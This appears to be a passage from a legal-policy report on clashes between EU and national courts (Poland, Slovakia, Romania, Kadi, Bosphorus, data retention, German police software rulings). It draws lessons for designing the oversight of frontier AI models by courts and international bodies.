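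According to a concept paper in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *EUnited in Diversity III*, the proceedings of a 2025 conference with national constitutional courts, EU law imposes no particular constitutional model and only draws "red lines" that neither the states nor the EU institutions may cross. The paper also states that only the Court of Justice may decide whether those institutions have stayed within their powers. A national court that objects can still explain its constitution to the Court, propose an answer and ask again if the reply is unsatisfactory, which was enough to change the result in *Taricco*.

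The Court of Justice has now claimed final authority more fully than before, which would not surprise pluralists like MacCormick. The German court has not withdrawn its rival claim. It is unclear whether the German court will make a second reference before acting the next time it seriously disagrees with the Court of Justice, though it would lose very little by doing so.

### The Tribunal rules again

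The judgment did not change the Tribunal's behaviour. On 10 September 2026 it answered questions from Poland's Supreme Court, sent in January 2024, about whether Polish courts must follow the Court of Justice on the appointment of judges. Wprost's *TK uderzył w kompetencje TSUE. „Żaden polski sąd nie jest związany”* (2026) reported that the Tribunal found EU provisions unconstitutional if the Court of Justice reads them as a basis for assessing Polish judicial appointments, and that it held no Polish court bound by that reading. Stanisław Piotrowicz, who presented the ruling, said that the Court of Justice's own independence was open to serious doubt.

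Five judges sat on the case, including Święczkowski. Critics objected that two of the five were "doubles", the Polish nickname for judges holding the seats that the Sejm filled twice in 2015. One judge, Jarosław Wyrembak, dissented, arguing that the Tribunal could not rule on the questions.

Enforcement faces the same obstacle as in Germany, because the Commission can act only against the state. *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (Wahl, 2026) points out that the Commission could return to the Court of Justice and ask for a fine. The government that would pay it agrees with the judgment and has tried to carry it out. Duda blocked two bills on the Tribunal, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, also an ally of PiS, has made clear that he will not sign such legislation. The coalition lacks the votes to override him.

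Wojciech Sadurski, in Verfassungsblog's *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (2025), thought the 2021 rulings had no practical significance because nobody took the Tribunal seriously any more. The government does ignore the Tribunal, but the President can still send it bills, and judges whose appointments are in doubt can still rely on its rulings. About 3,000 Polish judges owe their posts to the reshaped National Council of the Judiciary.

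Waiting for seats on the Tribunal to fall vacant may achieve more than litigation. Jaraczewski and Pech calculated in January 2026 that most of the seats would be vacant by about February 2027, which could let the Sejm elect a new majority. They also warned that Nawrocki might refuse to swear in the new judges, as Duda had in 2015. Poland could then have two rival groups of constitutional judges, each recognised by one political camp.

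### Slovakia writes the conflict into its constitution

In Slovakia the challenge came from parliament, which amended the constitution in September 2025 to assert the country's sovereignty over matters of national identity, particularly cultural and ethical questions. On 21 November the Commission opened an infringement procedure, which according to Silvestre alleges a breach of the primacy of EU law.

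The amendment was soon tested in practice, when the interior minister decided in August 2026 that Slovakia would not register same-sex marriages concluded abroad. The public broadcaster STVR's *Má prednosť ústava alebo právo EÚ?* ("Does the constitution or EU law take precedence?") reported that the matter would go to court. The Court of Justice accepts that family law belongs to the member states, but has held that they may not use it to restrict the free movement of same-sex couples.

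No test of judicial independence can detect this problem. Slovak judges could be entirely independent and still feel bound to apply the amendment, since applying the constitution is their job. A doctrine of reserved core principles gives a parliamentary majority a reason to create new principles when it expects to lose an argument under EU law. Italy's counter-limits and Germany's eternity clause are harder to exploit this way because they protect principles that long predate the dispute.

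### Romania: captured or mistaken?

A Romanian dispute in August 2026 raised the harder question of how to recognise a captured court. Dominic Fritz, the mayor of Timișoara, is a German citizen who could run because EU law gives EU citizens the right to stand in local elections in the member state where they live. On 17 August the Romanian Constitutional Court issued Decision 883, on a statute that affected his mandate.

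A week later two members of the European Parliament, Manfred Weber and Valérie Hayer, wrote to the Commission's president. They asked her to make the last €770 million of Romania's money from the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund depend on what happened to the statute. Their one-sentence legal argument was that Fritz held his office directly under EU law, so the Commission could act against its termination. Romania had until 31 August to qualify for the money.

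Pîrvulescu (2026), in *Nobody Called Karlsruhe Captured*, calls Decision 883 badly reasoned but objects that the letter treats a contested judgment as the product of a captured institution. His title draws a comparison with Germany, whose constitutional court defied the Court of Justice in 2020 without anyone concluding that the government controlled it.

He is right that a bad ruling is poor evidence of capture. Independent courts make mistakes, sometimes in their own country's favour, and a captured court can produce a well-argued judgment. A test based on results would also let EU institutions disqualify any court that ruled against them. The Polish record suggests better evidence:

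- **Appointments.** Did the judges take their seats in breach of the rules in force at the time, and did a court say so before the present dispute began?
- **Control of cases.** Who chooses the head of the court and the judges for each case, and can a government influence that choice?
- **Treatment of losses.** When the court ruled against the government, did the government publish the ruling and obey it?
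- **Use of references.** Did the court put its objection to the Court of Justice before acting on it?

Poland's Tribunal failed on all four counts. The German court had referred questions to the Court of Justice before its 2020 ruling, and the German government treated that ruling as binding. The Polish Tribunal's failure to refer is the weakest evidence that it lacked independence, because an independent but stubborn court might also decline to refer.

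For Romania, a complaint about one judgment does not answer the first three questions. If the statute violates Fritz's right to hold office, the Commission can bring an infringement procedure over it without deciding anything about the Constitutional Court. That would take longer than withholding money, but Romania could defend itself before judges. Political bargaining over funds also has a poor record. Jaraczewski and Pech complain that the Commission released Poland's frozen EU money for mere promises and so gave up its main means of pressure.

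### If national courts had a veto over AI rules

A design for AI oversight might let national constitutional courts block an order that violates a core principle of their constitution. This veto would be meant to protect citizens from a distant regulator, but a government that controls its constitutional court could use it to protect itself. Suppose the government uses a frontier model to monitor its opponents and the AI Office restricts the model. The court could lift the restriction in the name of constitutional identity, citing Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in support.

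Such a veto should therefore belong only to courts that meet published standards on appointments, tenure and the allocation of cases. Neither the AI Office nor the rest of the Commission should apply those standards, because they would be judging a court that might overrule them. The European Court of Human Rights is a better candidate. It has no stake in AI regulation, and it identified the Polish problem four and a half years before the Court of Justice did. But its ruling came more than five years after the disputed appointments, so it would have to check courts at regular intervals rather than wait for a conflict. A court should keep its veto, however unpopular its rulings are, until a check finds that it no longer meets the standards.

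Judicial independence would not solve the Slovak problem. A parliament that wanted to shelter a national AI developer could declare control over AI part of the country's constitutional identity, and honest judges would have to enforce that. The scheme could limit the veto to principles that were already in a state's constitution when it joined. The drawback is that some sincere constitutional reforms would not affect AI rules, though a state could still negotiate for a new principle to count.

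The designers would also have to decide what happens when a court loses its veto. Poland's government has ignored the country's Constitutional Tribunal for years, and transferring the veto to another Polish court would not have helped, because the other courts of last resort have irregular appointments too. It would be safer to let the veto lapse and apply the common rule until the court is repaired. People in that country would still need a way to challenge the AI Office, so they should be able to take their case directly to the EU courts.

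## Kadi and Bosphorus: European courts and UN sanctions

In the disputes with Germany, Italy and Poland, the Court of Justice wanted national courts to treat its rulings as final, but in *Kadi* it declined to treat a United Nations Security Council order that way. The Security Council had ordered every state to freeze one man's money, and under the UN Charter such orders prevail over other treaties. The Court refused to let the EU carry out the order without checking it. *Kadi* is probably the closest precedent for a global AI body ordering a restriction on a developer in Europe.

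### A name on a list

In 1999 the Security Council told all states to freeze the Taliban's funds, and in 2000 it extended the freeze to Osama bin Laden and his associates. A Sanctions Committee made up of all the Security Council's members kept the list. The EU applied the list through regulations, and the Commission copied new names into an annex. The European Court of Justice's *Kadi v Council & Commission* (2008) recounts that the committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, of Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, on 17 October 2001. The United States had asked for this after its Treasury listed him on 12 October. The Commission added him to the EU annex on 19 October.

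Nobody showed Kadi any evidence or gave him a hearing, and the UN had no court he could appeal to. In December 2001 he sued in the EU's lower court, then called the Court of First Instance and now the General Court, which dismissed his case in *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005). It reasoned that the member states had accepted the UN Charter before they founded the Community, so they could not have given the Community the power to disregard it. The EU institutions also had no discretion over the list, so any violation of Kadi's rights came from the Security Council. Reviewing the EU regulation would therefore mean reviewing the Security Council's resolution, which the judges thought they had no authority to do.

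They allowed one exception, for *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law from which not even the Security Council may depart, such as the ban on torture. The exception did not help Kadi, because the judges found that the freeze was temporary, that it allowed spending on food, rent and medicine, and that he could ask his government to take up his case with the committee.

### The reversal of 2008

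On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice (2008) overturned that judgment. It held that no international agreement can displace the constitutional principles of the Community's treaty, which include respect for fundamental rights. It would review only the EU regulation, not the UN resolution, so the resolution would keep its primacy in international law. The Court added that the UN Charter lets states choose how to implement resolutions. Even if the Charter formed part of Community law, it would rank above regulations but below fundamental rights.

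The distinction between the regulation and the resolution is legally sound, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If the EU lifted a freeze, its member states would still have a duty to the UN to impose it. The Council of the EU, where the member governments meet, later complained that this put member states in an impossible position.

The Commission argued that the Court should not intervene so long as the UN gave listed people an acceptable opportunity to be heard, a position close to *Solange*, the German court's doctrine of conditional deference. The judges examined the UN procedure and found it essentially diplomatic. The committee decided by consensus, so any member could block a removal from the list. Listed people could not appear before it or send a lawyer, and it did not have to tell them the reasons or evidence against them, or explain a refusal.

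The Court did not promise to defer if the UN improved this procedure. Poiares Maduro, the pluralist theorist who was Advocate General in the case, came closer. He suggested that an independent UN tribunal with real powers of review might have released the Community from its duty to provide review itself.

The judges made allowances for security. An authority may freeze money first and explain afterwards, because a warning would let the owner move it. It may also withhold some information from the person concerned. But the Council of the EU had disclosed no evidence, even to the Court, so the judges had nothing to review. They found violations of Kadi's rights to be heard, to an effective remedy and to property.

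### Three months and five allegations

The Court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and his co-claimant, the Al Barakaat foundation in Sweden, but kept the freeze in force for up to three months. It did so because an immediate annulment would have let them move their money before it could be frozen again, and the Court accepted that the listing might still prove justified.

The Sanctions Committee released a summary of its reasons on 21 October 2008. The Commission sent it to Kadi the next day and gave him until 10 November to comment. He replied with documents showing that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had each dropped criminal inquiries into his conduct. On 28 November the Commission listed him again in a new regulation, and ten days later it answered his comments. The regulation took effect on 3 December, exactly three months after the judgment, so the freeze never lapsed.

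Kadi sued again, and in 2010 the General Court annulled the new listing because the Commission had consulted him only for form's sake. The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed, with 13 other governments on their side. Advocate General Bot, in his opinion for the European Court of Justice, recommended only a limited review of the substance of such listings. The European Court of Justice (2013) wanted more than that, and set out what an EU authority must do when it applies a UN listing:

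- It must give the person at least the UN's summary of reasons, invite comments, and examine carefully and impartially whether the reasons hold up.
- If the person sues, the authority has to show that the reasons are well founded. The person does not have to disprove them.
- At least one reason must be specific, supported by the facts and sufficient on its own to justify the listing.
- The authority cannot plead secrecy against the judges. They may read confidential evidence and decide whether the person may see it too. If not, they can consider a summary, and must ask how far the person's inability to reply weakens the evidence.

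The Court held, contrary to the General Court, that the Commission had not violated Kadi's rights merely by failing to disclose evidence it had never received. But this did not help the Commission much, because the UN's summary was its only support for the listing.

The summary made five allegations. One was that Kadi's firms in Albania had passed money to extremists, but it named no firm, date or extremist, and the Court found it too vague. The other four were specific enough, but the Commission produced no evidence to support them against Kadi's detailed replies. One of these concerned his hiring in 1992 of a man with alleged links to bin Laden to run a charity's European offices. The judges thought this might have justified listing him in 2002 but, without further evidence, could not justify keeping him on the list in 2008.

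By then Kadi no longer needed the ruling to recover his money. The UN had lifted its measures against him in 2012, as FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013) noted, and the EU had followed. Before 2012 he had won in court twice, but his assets had stayed frozen. The General Court's annulment in 2010 did not free them because the annulment of an EU regulation takes effect only once any appeal has failed.

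### How the UN responded

The Security Council began to reform its procedure before the Court of Justice ruled. In December 2006 it created a "focal point", an office that listed people could ask for removal, and told states to give more detailed grounds when they proposed a name. In June 2008 it required the committee to publish a summary of reasons for every name on the list.

The largest change came in December 2009, when the Security Council created an Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from states, discusses the case with the person who wants to leave the list, and reports to the committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name on the list or one member refers the matter to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. By September 2024,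 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process, granting 71 requests and refusing 31 (United Nations, 2024).

The 2008 judgment cannot have caused the reforms that came before it, although Kadi's lawsuit and others like it were already under way. At a UN summit in 2005, governments had also asked the Security Council for fair and clear procedures. The judgment's most direct effect was modest. Seven weeks after the ruling, the committee released the reasons that the Commission needed to give Kadi.

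The case for a link to the Ombudsperson is stronger, though still circumstantial. The Security Council created the office 15 months after the judgment, in a resolution that took note of legal challenges to the sanctions. It also limited the Ombudsperson to the list that courts had been attacking. A United Nations (2024) page of statistics shows that people on other UN lists still go through the focal point. But the Al-Qaida list was also unusual in naming private individuals with no tie to any government, which alone might have seemed to call for a special procedure. The Court of Justice was also not the only critic, since Canada's Federal Court called the UN system a denial of basic legal remedies in June 2009.

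Pressure from courts therefore probably led the Security Council to create the Ombudsperson, and *Kadi* was probably the largest source of that pressure because the ruling threatened the sanctions in 27 countries at once. It is hard to say more without records of what the Council's members said to one another.

The Court of Justice gave the UN little credit for the change. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) points out that the Court did not follow Bot's view of how the Ombudsperson's existence should affect its review. It held that the UN procedure still did not guarantee effective judicial protection. In *Solange II*, the German court had responded to progress by suspending its review, but the Court of Justice kept reviewing UN listings as strictly as before. Kadi left the UN list through the Ombudsperson process, and his removal applied worldwide, which the Court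 could not have achieved.

### Bosphorus and equivalent protection

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg took a more deferential approach in a case that also began with UN sanctions. In 1992 Bosphorus Airways, a Turkish charter company, leased two aircraft from Yugoslavia's national airline. In 1993 the Irish government impounded one of them, which was in Dublin for maintenance, under a Community regulation that applied UN sanctions against Yugoslavia. The company had no part in the war there. Ireland's Supreme Court made a preliminary reference to the Court of Justice, which ruled in 1996 that the regulation covered the aircraft. By the time the Irish judges applied that ruling, the lease had expired.

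Bosphorus Airways could not sue the Community in Strasbourg, because the Community was not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so it sued Ireland. In *Bosphorus v Ireland*, decided on 30 June 2005, the Strasbourg court found that Ireland had no discretion and had only done what Community law required. It also found that the Community's protection of fundamental rights, in substance and in enforcement, was at least equivalent to the Convention's. "Equivalent" meant comparable, since requiring identical protection would have obstructed international cooperation. The court therefore presumed that Ireland had respected the Convention. A claimant can rebut this presumption by showing that protection was "manifestly deficient" in the particular case, but Bosphorus Airways failed to do so and lost.

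This is conditional deference with a better safeguard than the German version. Since the banana ruling of 2000, a claimant in Karlsruhe has had to show a general decline in European protection, while a claimant in Strasbourg only has to show that protection failed in one case. The Strasbourg court also tightened its conditions in *Michaud v France* (2012), where it refused to apply the presumption because the French court had not made a preliminary reference, so the EU's own system of protection had never fully operated.

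The first successful rebuttal of the presumption came almost 16 years after *Bosphorus*, in *Bivolaru and Moldovan v France*, decided on 25 March 2021. France had surrendered both men to Romania under European arrest warrants. The French judges surrendered Moldovan despite solid information that he would have only two to three square metres of space in an overcrowded prison. The Strasbourg court found the protection of his rights manifestly deficient and held that France had violated the ban on inhuman treatment. It did not apply the presumption to Bivolaru, because the French court had not referred an open question about his refugee status to the Luxembourg court, but it found no violation in his case.

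Moldovan's victory was consistent with the Court of Justice's case law. That court had ruled in 2016 that judges must not surrender someone who faces a real risk of such treatment, so the French judges had misapplied EU law as well. The Strasbourg court has not yet found the presumption rebutted in a case where EU law itself prevented national judges from complying with the Convention.

The Strasbourg court has not decided whether the UN protects rights well enough to earn the same presumption. In *Al-Dulimi v Switzerland* (2016), about a man on the UN's Iraq sanctions list, it left the question open but held that Swiss judges should at least have checked that the listing was not arbitrary. This is a lighter check than the Court of Justice requires.

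### The autonomy of EU law

In *Kadi* the Court of Justice also relied on the autonomy of EU law, the principle that only the EU's own courts may definitively interpret EU law and that no outside treaty may alter the division of powers in the EU treaties. The principle matters most when the EU wants to submit to an outside court. The Court can examine a planned agreement, and if it objects, the EU cannot join unless the agreement or the EU treaties are amended.

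The Court used this power against the human rights convention, which the Lisbon Treaty obliges the EU to join. In the European Court of Justice's *Opinion 2/13* (2014) it found a draft accession agreement incompatible with the treaties, and its objections included these:

- The Convention would require member states to check one another's respect for rights, while EU law generally requires them to trust each other.
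- Member states could take disputes about EU law to Strasbourg, which Article 344 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids.
- When a case involved both the EU and a member state, the Strasbourg court might have to judge how EU law divides responsibility between them.
- Strasbourg would decide whether the Court of Justice had already ruled on a point of EU law, and so whether to wait for it.
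- Strasbourg could review foreign policy acts that the Court of Justice itself has no power to review.

*EU court opinion a major setback for human rights in Europe*, a joint statement by the International Commission of Jurists, Amnesty International and the AIRE Centre, called the result regrettable. Negotiators could meet several of the Court's objections with better drafting. The foreign policy objection is harder to defend after *Kadi*, because the Court had condemned the UN in that case for leaving people without a judge but now refused to let an outside judge hear complaints that no EU judge could hear.

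The Court was more accommodating in Opinion 1/17, delivered on 30 April 2019. Belgium had asked about the tribunal in the EU's trade agreement with Canada, which lets foreign investors claim compensation. The Court approved the tribunal because it would interpret only the trade agreement, treating EU law as a matter of fact and following the meaning that EU courts give it. The tribunal could award money but not annul an EU act, and the EU would decide whether it or a member state should answer a claim. The agreement also prevented the tribunal from questioning the level of protection the EU chooses for public interests such as health and safety.

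The two opinions differ mainly because the Strasbourg court, under the 2013 draft, would sometimes have had to settle what EU law means or who holds power under it, while the Canadian tribunal could reach its decisions without doing so.

### Accession in December 2026

The Court had already blocked accession in 1996. According to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), it held that joining the Convention would significantly change the Community's system, and that the treaties then gave the Community no power to make such a change. After the second refusal, talks resumed only in 2020. In March 2023 the negotiators unanimously and provisionally agreed on a revised text, which the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) warmly welcomed. The negotiators left the foreign policy problem for the EU to solve internally.

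The Commission asked the Court of Justice for a new opinion in November 2025, according to *Between lights and shadows*. The Court has scheduled the hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. Butler (2026), in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, argues that it should refuse again because the treaties' design for foreign policy has not changed since 2014. The best reply is the Court's own ruling of September 2024 that EU courts may review foreign policy acts that do not directly involve political or strategic choices. This narrows the gap between what EU courts and the Strasbourg court could review, but Strasbourg could still receive complaints about the choices that EU courts cannot review.

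After a favourable opinion, accession would still require, on the EU side, a unanimous vote of the governments, the European Parliament's consent and approval by every member state (Council of the EU, 2025). Until the EU accedes, people who think an EU act violates the Convention must sue a member state, as Bosphorus Airways did.

### What an international AI body would need

An international AI body of the kind now under discussion would have less legal authority than the Security Council, because its orders, unlike the Council's, would not prevail over other treaties. European courts reviewed even the Security Council's sanctions, so the new body could not expect its orders to be immune from review. If the EU joined the body's founding treaty, that treaty would rank above the AI Act but below fundamental rights.

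Suppose the body concludes that a frontier model can help design pathogens and orders its members to stop the model's distribution. The EU adopts a measure that repeats the order, and the developer sues in Luxembourg. Under the *Kadi* rules, the EU could impose the ban without warning if a warning would let the developer release the model first, but it would have to give reasons soon afterwards. A bare statement that the model poses an unacceptable risk would fail, as the allegation about the Albanian firms did. The body would have to identify the model version, the tests it ran and the result that crossed its threshold, though one well-documented finding would be enough.

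Evidence would probably cause the most trouble. The Commission lost in 2013 because the UN had given it only a summary. An AI body would hold dangerous test results, trade secrets and perhaps intelligence from governments, and would be tempted to share just as little. Its founding treaty should therefore oblige it to show European judges the underlying evidence, and to give the developer a summary where full disclosure would be unsafe. This should be easier than in terrorism cases, because showing a developer tests of its own model usually wouldn't expose an informant. The evidence would also go out of date much faster than in Kadi's case. A test may mean little once the developer has added safeguards or competitors have released similar models, so the body should have to repeat its tests to keep a ban in force.

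The body would also need a reviewer independent of the officials who issue its orders. The UN Ombudsperson is a useful minimum, but the office depends on states for information and the Security Council can overrule it. A panel with power to obtain the evidence and lift an order would come much closer to what European judges mean by judicial protection, though the Court of Justice has never said that even such a panel would end its own review. The Strasbourg court might apply its presumption, but only where governments had no discretion. If governments could choose how to restrict a model, the court would review their choice in full, so the drafters have a reason to make the body's orders precise.

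The panel's powers would have to stay within the limits of Opinion 1/17. It could interpret the body's founding treaty and cancel the body's own orders. If it could also annul decisions of the AI Office, or give binding rulings on what the AI Act means, the Court of Justice would probably stop the EU from joining.

The panel would need deadlines of weeks, since Kadi waited almost twelve years for the final judgment in his case. The three-month repair period is worth copying, because it lets a court rule against a faulty procedure without putting a dangerous model back on the market. But the Commission used those months to confirm its earlier decision, and answered Kadi's objections only afterwards. Someone other than the officials who issued the original order should therefore decide whether to renew it.

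## Data retention and police data analysis in the constitutional courts

European courts have also clashed over phone records and police databases. These disputes most closely resemble those over AI regulation because they involve technology that private companies supply, personal data about almost everyone, and governments that invoke national security. They also help settle when a national court may protect people more strongly than EU law does.

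### Storing everyone's phone records

Phone and internet companies record who contacts whom, when and from where. Most EU member states made companies keep these records for every customer, in case the police or the intelligence services needed them later. In 2014 the Court of Justice annulled the EU directive that required this, and in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) it held that member states could not impose the same blanket duty through their own laws. Many kept their laws anyway. Courts in France, Belgium and the United Kingdom then asked the Court of Justice to reconsider.

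Several governments argued that EU law did not apply, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument on 6 October 2020 in *La Quadrature du Net* and a parallel British case. The Court's *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation requiring* (2020) explains that a law ordering companies to store data or hand it over falls under the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications, even if its purpose is national security. The directive excludes state security, as the AI Act excludes national security, but the Court limited the directive's exclusion to what the state does itself.

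The Court then set different limits for different records:

- A state may make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data (who contacted whom, when and where) only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must have a time limit, and a court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review it.
- To fight serious crime, a state may have companies keep such data only for particular groups of people or particular places.
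- Companies may have to keep everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, for a limited period.
- They may have to keep customers' names and other identity details without any time limit.

The authorities may also order a company to preserve data it already holds once they reasonably suspect a serious crime. Lawyers call this expedited retention. During a sufficiently serious threat to national security, a state may run automated analysis on all users' traffic and location data. That permission is more useful to governments today than in 2020, because AI can draw far more from the same records.

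### France keeps the records

On 21 April 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, applied this answer to complaints by digital rights groups and the telecoms company Free. The prime minister had asked it to disregard the Court of Justice's ruling as ultra vires, as the German Constitutional Court had done a year earlier with a ruling on bond purchases. The judges refused in *French Data Network et autres* (2021), holding that French administrative courts may not check whether the Court of Justice has respected the division of powers between the Union and its member states.

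But they kept a different reservation. The constitution remains at the top of French law. A French judge must set aside an EU rule, as the Court of Justice interprets it, if the rule would leave a constitutional requirement without effective protection and EU law does not protect that requirement equally well. The judge may do so only as far as the constitution demands, and should first look for the reading of the Court's ruling that best fits the constitution.

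This resembles the conditional deference of the *Solange* rulings, but here it benefits the government. In Germany, traders relied on constitutional rights against public authorities, whereas the French government relied on constitutional aims, such as preventing terrorism and finding offenders, against people claiming their right to privacy.

At this point the French judges reasoned from Article 4(2) that these security aims fall wholly or mainly within the member states' powers, so EU law could not be protecting them as well as the French constitution does. They did not treat the article as placing data retention outside EU law. Their reasoning makes the French test easy to meet in security cases. EU law will nearly always protect an aim less fully if the treaties leave that aim to the states, so the French court can nearly always review the result.

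The judges next examined whether France faced a serious enough threat. They cited six terrorist attacks in 2020, which had killed seven people and injured eleven, and two plots foiled in early 2021. They also cited foreign espionage, including against French companies, and growing activity by radical groups. They found that these threats justified keeping everyone's traffic and location data for a year, but required the government to reassess the threat at least annually.

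The government did lose on some points. According to the Conseil d'État's *Connection data* (2021), an English summary of the ruling, the intelligence services needed approval from an independent authority before using the data, but the existing commission could only give advice. No prime minister had ever overridden the commission's advice to refuse access, but the judges still wanted its opinions to be binding and gave the government six months to change the rules.

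The French judges also held that France could not make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. The Court of Justice had suggested targeted retention for serious crime, but the French judges found it unworkable, partly because the range of a phone mast does not follow district boundaries. Nobody can identify in advance first-time offenders or people who will use a prepaid phone for a week. Singling out residents of certain areas would also breach the constitutional principle of equality. The judges therefore let investigators use expedited retention to freeze data that companies were already keeping for national security. With that data available, they saw no conflict between EU law and the constitution for as long as the threat to national security lasted.

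Vedaschi, a legal scholar at Bocconi University, describes this as an attempt to "customize" the European ruling for France. She notes that the French court also loosened the Court of Justice's restriction to "serious" crime by accepting a "sufficient degree" of seriousness. *France's highest court validates mass surveillance in the long term*, published by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the corrections superficial. That criticism is largely right. Espionage and extremism never stop, so a French government can probably find a qualifying threat every year, which makes the exception the norm. Letting the police use data retained for national security also restored much of what the Court of Justice had forbidden.

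The French judges could have asked the Court of Justice whether investigators may use the stored data in this way, as the Italian Constitutional Court had sent it a further question in *Taricco*. They did not, and in April 2022 the Court of Justice ruled in an Irish case that the police may not use data kept for national security to investigate other serious crime. The ruling undermined the compromise that had allowed the French court to avoid choosing between EU law and the constitution.

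### Belgium annuls its law

The Belgian Constitutional Court ruled one day after the French court. Belgium's 2016 law required companies to keep all residents' communications data for 12 months (FRA, *Belgium / Constitutional Court / 57/2021*). It replaced a 2013 law that the same court had annulled. Parliament had added safeguards on access to the data and believed that these made blanket storage acceptable, according to the court's note on its judgment (Belgian Constitutional Court, 2021).

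The Belgian judges had at first seemed sympathetic. They made their preliminary reference in 2018, although *Tele2 Sverige* had already answered the main question. They pointed out that most member states were struggling to comply, and asked whether the answer would change if the Court of Justice considered a state's duty to investigate the sexual abuse of children. Diritti Comparati's *The Belgian Constitutional Court's data retention judgment* describes this as an open invitation to the Court to reconsider its position.

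The Court of Justice allowed general storage of IP addresses, which may be the only way to trace someone who shares abuse images online, and created an exception for threats to national security. But it kept the ban on blanket storage of traffic and location data for fighting crime. The Belgian judges followed the ruling closely and quoted many paragraphs of it. Because the Belgian law did not distinguish identity details from traffic data, they annulled the whole duty to retain data. They also accepted that they could not keep the law in force while parliament wrote a new one.

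The Belgian court annulled the law for breaching EU law, thereby accepting the Court of Justice's reading of Article 4(2), under which a duty imposed on companies stays within EU law even if it serves national security. It could have resisted by relying on its 2016 ruling that transfers of power to international organisations must not undermine Belgium's national identity or the basic values of its constitution, but it did not. Diritti Comparati attributes this to Belgium's long tradition of giving precedence to international law, and calls the exchange a mature dialogue, though one in which the Court of Justice gave up some of its own consistency.

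Belgium and France therefore gave people different protection under the same Court of Justice judgment. Belgium's 2016 law could no longer be used for blanket storage, while French customers' records were still kept for a year. Part of the difference was legitimate, because the Court had made storage depend on the threat each country faced. That reasoning did not justify France's decision to share the stored records with criminal investigators.

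### A footballer and a secret file

A claim about national security is hard to test if nobody outside the intelligence services may see the evidence. *EU citizenship* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises *Bukla*, in which the Court of Justice dealt with this problem on 16 July 2026. A foreign footballer, PQ, had lived in Hungary since 2005 and had two Hungarian children with his Hungarian partner. In 2020 he applied for a settlement permit. A security agency, the Constitutional Protection Office, declared him a threat without giving reasons. Its opinion bound the immigration police, who had not seen the evidence either. They refused the permit, ordered him to leave and banned him from returning for ten years.

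In 2024, the Court of Justice had already objected to this procedure for residence permits, partly in PQ's own case. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, responded by having a public prosecutor read the secret file and tell the judge whether the person was dangerous. Matevžič (2026) is a legal officer of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group involved in these cases. In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, she points out that the prosecutor could not tell the person anything, and that the judge did not have to explain why the prosecutor's view was convincing. Hungarian courts must follow such Kúria rulings even when the rulings conflict with the case law of the Court of Justice.

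In *Bukla* the Court of Justice held that the prosecutor was not an adequate substitute. PQ must learn the essence of the grounds against him and be able to use it in his defence. The immigration authority must also be free to weigh his circumstances itself, including his children's dependence on him. EU law does not require judges to be able to declassify the file. But if the security agency withholds its grounds and evidence, the judge must be able to draw conclusions from the refusal and to decide the case only on what the authorities have provided.

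This rule puts pressure on the agency to either disclose its secret information or drop its case. Matevžič reports that after an earlier ruling on asylum, Hungarian agencies several times avoided disclosing their reasons by issuing a new opinion that the person was no longer a risk. In other cases they disclosed a single sentence citing an article of the criminal code. These responses suggest that some of the original assessments were weak, though an agency might also drop a sound case to protect a source.

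The same difficulty would arise if an agency relied on AI to identify a threat. Telling someone that a system had given them a high risk score would hardly convey the essence of the grounds, because they could not answer it. The agency would have to state the facts behind the score, and it could do so only if its officers could find them using the system.

### Police software in Hesse and Hamburg

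Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered similar police software on 16 February 2023. In 2017 the state of Hesse had bought Gotham, a data analysis system made by the American company Palantir, and named its version hessenDATA. According to the court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the platform combined three police databases with phone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. Officers could search all of it at once for links between people, places and events. At the time of the hearing, 2,099 people had access, and the police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year.

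Hesse gave the system a legal basis in 2018. In 2019 Hamburg passed a statute that copied most of Hesse's, but never used it. Both statutes let the police analyse data to avert a danger or to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger existed. Eleven people brought constitutional complaints. The court reviewed only the second purpose because the complainants had not properly substantiated their other objections. That purpose accounted for about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases.

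The judges relied on the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to control the use of their data. In their view, the police intruded on this right in two ways, by using data for purposes other than those for which they had collected it and by using software to produce knowledge that no officer could have found by hand. The software could build a near-complete profile of someone from scattered records. It could also direct suspicion at people who had done nothing wrong, since the databases included victims and witnesses.

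The court accepted that such software can be lawful and useful. It made the conditions depend on how deeply the analysis intrudes, which in turn depends on the data and methods the statute allows:

| How far the analysis intrudes | When the police may use it |
|---|---|
| Deeply, for example by profiling people's movements, behaviour or relationships | Only to protect especially important interests, such as life, liberty or the security of the state, and only if there is an identifiable danger to them |
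| Less deeply, because the statute limits the data and the methods | Either an identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or a lower degree of danger if the interests are especially important |
| No further than officers could get by hand, only more slowly | It may be enough to respect the purposes for which the police may use the data |

Specific facts, not just general police experience, must show an identifiable danger. The facts must indicate what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and point to particular people whom the police can target.

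If a state wants its police to analyse data before such a danger exists, its parliament must itself limit the data and methods, and must expressly rule out self-learning systems. The judges worried that such systems create their own criteria for suspicion, which officers and courts may be unable to check. Hamburg had tried to exclude AI by replacing "analysis" with "interpretation", which the judges considered far too unclear.

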